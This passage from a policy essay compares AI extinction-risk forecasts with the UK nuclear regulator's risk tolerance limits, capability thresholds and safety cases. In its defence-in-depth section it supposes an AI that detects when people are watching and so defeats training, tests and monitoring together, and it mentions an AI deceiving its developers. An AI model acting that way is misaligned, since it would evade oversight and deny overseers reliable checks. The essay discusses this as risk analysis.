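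The duty to reduce risk still applies below the lower line. A plant above the upper line doesn't automatically have to close. ONR may let it run if the operator shows that no practicable measure would reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later.

### What the regulator adds because it distrusts the numbers

ONR wants operators to compare a "best estimate" of risk with its tolerance limits, but it does not specify that this estimate should be the mean. If the uncertainty range extends a hundredfold on either side of a median of 1 in 100,000, the median is tolerable but the mean, about 1 in 2,000, is unacceptable.

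Because any estimate may be wrong, ONR also expects safety margins. Operators should allow for uncertainty by using cautious data and assumptions, such as treating a steel pipe as weaker than tests suggest. ONR warns that this caution can backfire, because analysts who assume that a severe accident would overwhelm any equipment may wrongly conclude that no extra equipment is worth buying. But best estimates can miss a small change in conditions that makes an accident much worse. ONR therefore asks operators to vary their assumptions and check how the results change.

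The third addition is defence in depth, a series of barriers that should be as independent as possible. ONR lists five levels: preventing faults, detecting them, controlling them, limiting severe accidents, and protecting people outside the site after a release. If a calculation understates how often the first barrier fails, the others still offer protection.

Independent safeguards would be hard to achieve for AI. Suppose a developer relies on safety training, testing before release, monitoring during use and an off switch, and each fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 1 time in 10,000. But a system that can tell when people are watching might defeat the training, the tests and the monitoring at once, leaving only the off switch. If there is a 5% chance of this, all four fail about 1 time in 200, fifty times as often.

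ONR doesn't apply its numerical framework to sabotage and terrorism because it considers threats from an "intelligent adversary", who plans its actions, unsuitable for numerical risk estimates. It instead judges how attractive and vulnerable a target is and how bad the consequences would be. Many feared AI catastrophes also involve an intelligent adversary, such as a criminal who uses AI to design a pathogen or an AI system that deceives its developers. ONR has decades of operating records and still doesn't estimate the probability of sabotage, which is a reason to distrust precise estimates of the risk from a deceptive AI system that nobody has built.

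### Converting estimates for 2100 into yearly risks

To compare the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts) with ONR's lines, we need yearly risks. If the yearly risk f is constant over the 78 years, then

f = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78)

where P is the probability by 2100. The results are about 5 in 100,000 a year for the superforecasters and 39 in 100,000 for the experts.

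Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying from AI is at least as high as the yearly risk of extinction. ONR's upper and lower lines for one person's yearly risk of death are 10 in 100,000 and 0.1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' estimate falls between them, which makes it tolerable by ONR's standard, but the experts' estimate is almost four times the upper line.

The medians also hide disagreement within each group. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the tournament's quartiles, the estimates that mark off the lowest and highest quarter of each group:

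| Estimate of extinction by 2100 | Probability | Yearly risk, in 100,000 | Region for one person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, lower quartile | close to 0 | close to 0 | unclear |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 4.9 | tolerable |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 13 | unacceptable |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 3.2 | tolerable |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 39 | unacceptable |
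| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 160 | unacceptable |

The upper tolerance limit corresponds to a probability of about 0.78% by 2100. Forecasters and experts each have members with estimates above and below it, so a regulator couldn't settle whether the risk is unacceptable by trusting one group over the other.

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which hardly anyone believes. The superforecasters' median estimates for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity imply that the yearly risk changes, from about 1 in 100,000 until 2030 to 36 in 100,000 for the next two decades and 28 in 100,000 after that.

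Even the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk, 0.38%, can be unacceptable if the risk is concentrated in a few years. Spread evenly over 38 years, that risk reaches ONR's upper line each year. If it all falls within five years, perhaps just after someone builds the first superhuman system, the annual risk is more than seven times the line.

ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a temporary high risk just because the average over a longer period looks low. It allows periods of higher risk if the operator can justify them, for example while dismantling an old facility. An AI developer could similarly argue that a few dangerous years would lead to well-controlled systems that protect people from other disasters. But ONR also expects the operator to consider how to reverse the step or regain control if something goes wrong, and nobody can guarantee either for a step that might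 kill everyone.

### Why a limit on one person's risk may not suit extinction

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between deaths that happen separately and deaths that happen together. If 10 million people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in unrelated accidents, about 1,000 die each year and their society survives. If there is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that all 10 million die at once, each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same, but the society could end in a single day.

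ONR's separate line for accidents that kill 100 or more people partly reflects this concern. Every estimate in the table except the superforecasters' lower quartile is above that line and therefore unacceptable. The probability of extinction by 2100 would have to be below 0.08% to meet it.

Extinction would kill about 80 million times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. The chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than that, so nobody could show that a new technology meets the limit, and the limit would amount to a ban.

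The comparison may also be unfair to AI, because ONR's line applies to one nuclear site, while the tournament's estimates cover all AI. If 200 nuclear sites each had exactly the maximum tolerable risk, the chance of an accident with 100 deaths at one of them would be 0.2% a year, higher than any yearly risk in the table. If the AI risk were divided among, say, ten companies, each company's share of the superforecasters' median would be about 0.5 in 100,000, which meets the line, while its share of the experts' median would be 3.9 in 100,000, which doesn't. But dividing the risk among more companies doesn't reduce the total, and if a regulator judged each company separately, the total could keep rising as new companies entered the industry.

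People tolerate nuclear risks partly because they benefit from the electricity. According to ONR, its accident targets came from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy statements about the relative risks of different activities. The benefits of AI could be much larger or smaller than those of nuclear power, and the risk of extinction falls on people who never agreed to it and may gain little. The nuclear limits are therefore useful for comparison, but they don't show how much extinction risk people would or should accept.

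### Which conclusions survive the disagreement

Most of the estimates are too high for the risk to be broadly acceptable. To meet that standard on the line for one person, the probability of extinction by 2100 must be below about 1 in 13,000, or 0.008%. LeCun's estimate of "below 0.01%" might qualify, although he gave no date, and so might some superforecasters' estimates. Both groups' medians are far above this threshold.

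The claim that the risk is unacceptable holds under the tolerance limit for events that kill 100 or more people, but not under the limit for risk to one person. Neither limit was designed for AI, so this difference is a poor basis for a ban.

Both medians support the conclusion that developers should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Whether the yearly risk was 5 or 39 in 100,000, a British inspector would ask a developer what more it could do.

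A disproportion factor of 10 can make the two medians lead to the same decision. Suppose a country of 50 million people values preventing a death at £2 million, and a safeguard would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth. By the superforecasters' median, it would prevent about 24 deaths a year on average, worth £49 million. By the experts' median, it would prevent about 195, worth £390 million. If the safeguard costs £300 million a year, it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test only on the experts' figure, but with the factor of 10 it passes on both. A safeguard that costs £2 billion a year would still pass only on the experts' figure.

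This calculation counts only deaths in one country and assumes that the safeguard cuts the risk by a hundredth, a figure that may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with their economic model. Their planner would pay large sums to reduce even a low risk of extinction, whether or not the benefit of greater wealth is bounded.

### The case against using the probabilities in policy

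Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these comparisons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government needs a reason to believe a probability before acting on it, and that nobody has given such a reason for estimates of extinction from AI.

A record of similar events can be a reason to trust a probability estimate. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Tetlock has defended this method for much less ordinary events, such as Greece leaving the euro, which an analyst could compare with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone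 will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can make it possible to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never been observed. No one has seen an asteroid impact cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to make agriculture collapse. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, we can't infer from their estimates whether people could control such a system.

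Estimates of AI catastrophe rest only on the forecaster's own judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are guesses, though they look like measurements.

Their political argument is that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government forbids companies to release AI models that anyone can download and modify. It owes an explanation to the people who would have used them, and "the median expert said 3%" doesn't give them a reason to expect a catastrophe. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so an unfounded difference between estimates of 0.01% and 1% could change the law.

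Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret the numbers consistently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

British nuclear law, by contrast, puts the burden of explanation on the company, not the public. A company can't run a reactor until it has a licence, and it must show that it has reduced the risk far enough. The same rule for AI would require developers to justify building the system. But the contents of a reactor core are known to be lethal, while many people doubt that AI could cause extinction at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is more persuasive where the hazard itself is in dispute, and becomes less persuasive as evidence of the hazard accumulates.

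### Replies to the case against probabilities

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is, and that expressing the judgement in words instead of numbers obscures it. Governments also have to plan for events with hardly any precedent, such as a war turning nuclear.

Numbers also let people catch contradictions that phrases like "very unlikely" can hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million. They also see a 1% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a national power grid, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. Then their present estimate should be at least 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the figure they gave.

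This reply shows that probabilities help people reason and argue, but not that the numbers are accurate enough for a regulator to compare with a limit. Consistent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a different objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and say that they are likely to increase the risk of extinction. This claim about extinction risk is also a prediction about an event without precedent, so it needs the same kind of support. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to be useful if the risk is high.

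This objection is sound. An official who disregards the experts' 3% because it has no reliable basis must also disregard LeCun's "below 0.01%". The lack of a reliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that costly or coercive policies need better evidence than milder ones. For example, a rule requiring companies to report dangerous failures needs less evidence than a ban on training large models.

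### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI companies mostly avoid the dispute by not comparing probabilities with limits. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for managing severe risks. The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. For example, a company might decide to restrict who can use a model and guard it more closely against theft once the model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. OpenAI's medium and high ratings for biological risk work roughly this way.

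American aviation rules limit how often the harm itself may occur, whereas a capability threshold applies to something that might lead to harm. Under these rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Capability thresholds have a counterpart in nuclear regulation. ONR distinguishes a hazard, something that could cause harm, from a risk, the chance that it will. Where the hazard is high or the risk is poorly understood, ONR lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard. Capability thresholds similarly focus on the hazard, and developers can test what a model can do today without estimating the probability of extinction by 2100.

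However, a model's capabilities can be a poor guide to the harm it causes. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often don't account for factors outside the model, such as who wants to attack and what else they would need. In the laboratory trial, for example, models from a generation that did well on written virology tests gave novices no detectable help. A weak model can also be more dangerous than its test scores suggest if a company connects it to a power grid.

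Choosing a threshold also requires a judgement about risk, even if nobody writes it down. If a company adds safeguards at one level of ability but not at the level below, it has in effect decided that the lower level is safe enough without them. Outsiders can't check that decision unless they know what harm the company expected and how likely it thought that harm was.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some existing level. That level may be the risk from the company's previous model, from a competitor's model or in the world before such systems existed. European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. But if each AI model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, increases that look small individually accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the risk by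 10% would make it about 2.6 times as high.

Some companies also plan to write safety cases, the structured arguments that nuclear operators use to show that a plant is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the name but little of the method. Engineers build a safety case from the first design decisions until the system is retired, whereas the AI versions mostly concern the moment of release, when developers argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious problem. The paper argues that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

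### Proposals for numerical limits and bands

In 2024, Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies derive capability thresholds from explicit risk limits. A company would first decide the highest probability of a given amount of harm it would accept, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit. The thresholds would still guide everyday decisions, because risk estimates are too unreliable to do so alone. Stating the limit would let readers see what level of risk the company considered tolerable and dispute it.

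In 2025, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the "Compton constant", which is the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends with humans losing control. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb and reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 is over a thousand times higher than that limit, and the experts' is 10,000 times higher. Compton's colleagues could calculate how nuclear reactions spread through air, but nobody has equations like that for control of AI.

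Jackson and colleagues describe a method that adapts nuclear risk assessment to AI and places risks in bands instead of giving single numbers. The ordinary nuclear method requires analysts to specify most failures in advance, which they can't do for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. In the adapted method, assessors list the features of a system that could cause harm, including its abilities, its knowledge and what it can access. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, then assign the risk to a band and record their assumptions and doubts.

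The result depends on the width of the bands. If each band covers a factor of ten and a boundary falls at 10 in 100,000 a year, the superforecasters' median lies in the band below ONR's upper line and the experts' median lies in the band above it. The bands then reproduce the disagreement between the two groups. If a single band runs from 1 to 100 in 100,000, it contains both medians and the line, so the regulator cannot tell from the comparison whether the risk exceeds the limit. The wider band represents the evidence better, but it does not help an official who needs a yes-or-no answer.

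The European Union's code of practice under the AI Act, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks, broadly those that could affect society as a whole. It calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and experts don't agree on which methods qualify. One company could therefore report a yearly probability of mass deaths while another reports a band for the extra risk over its previous model. A regulator couldn't compare the two reports or hold both to the same limit.
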